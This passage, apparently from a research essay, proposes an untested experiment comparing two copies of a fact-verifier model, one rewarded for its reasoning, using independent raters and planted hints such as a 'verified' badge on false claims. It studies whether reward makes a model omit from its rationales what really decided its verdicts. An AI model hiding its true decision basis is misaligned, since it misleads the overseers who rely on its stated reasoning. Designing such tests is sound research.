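No one has directly tested any of these remedies on a fact verifier trained to meet all three criteria. Such a test would start with two copies of one model and reward only one for its reasoning. People who had no part in the training would then score both sets of rationales. Planted hints, such as a "verified" badge on false claims, would show whether the copy with the better rationales had also become more likely to leave out of them what decided its verdicts.
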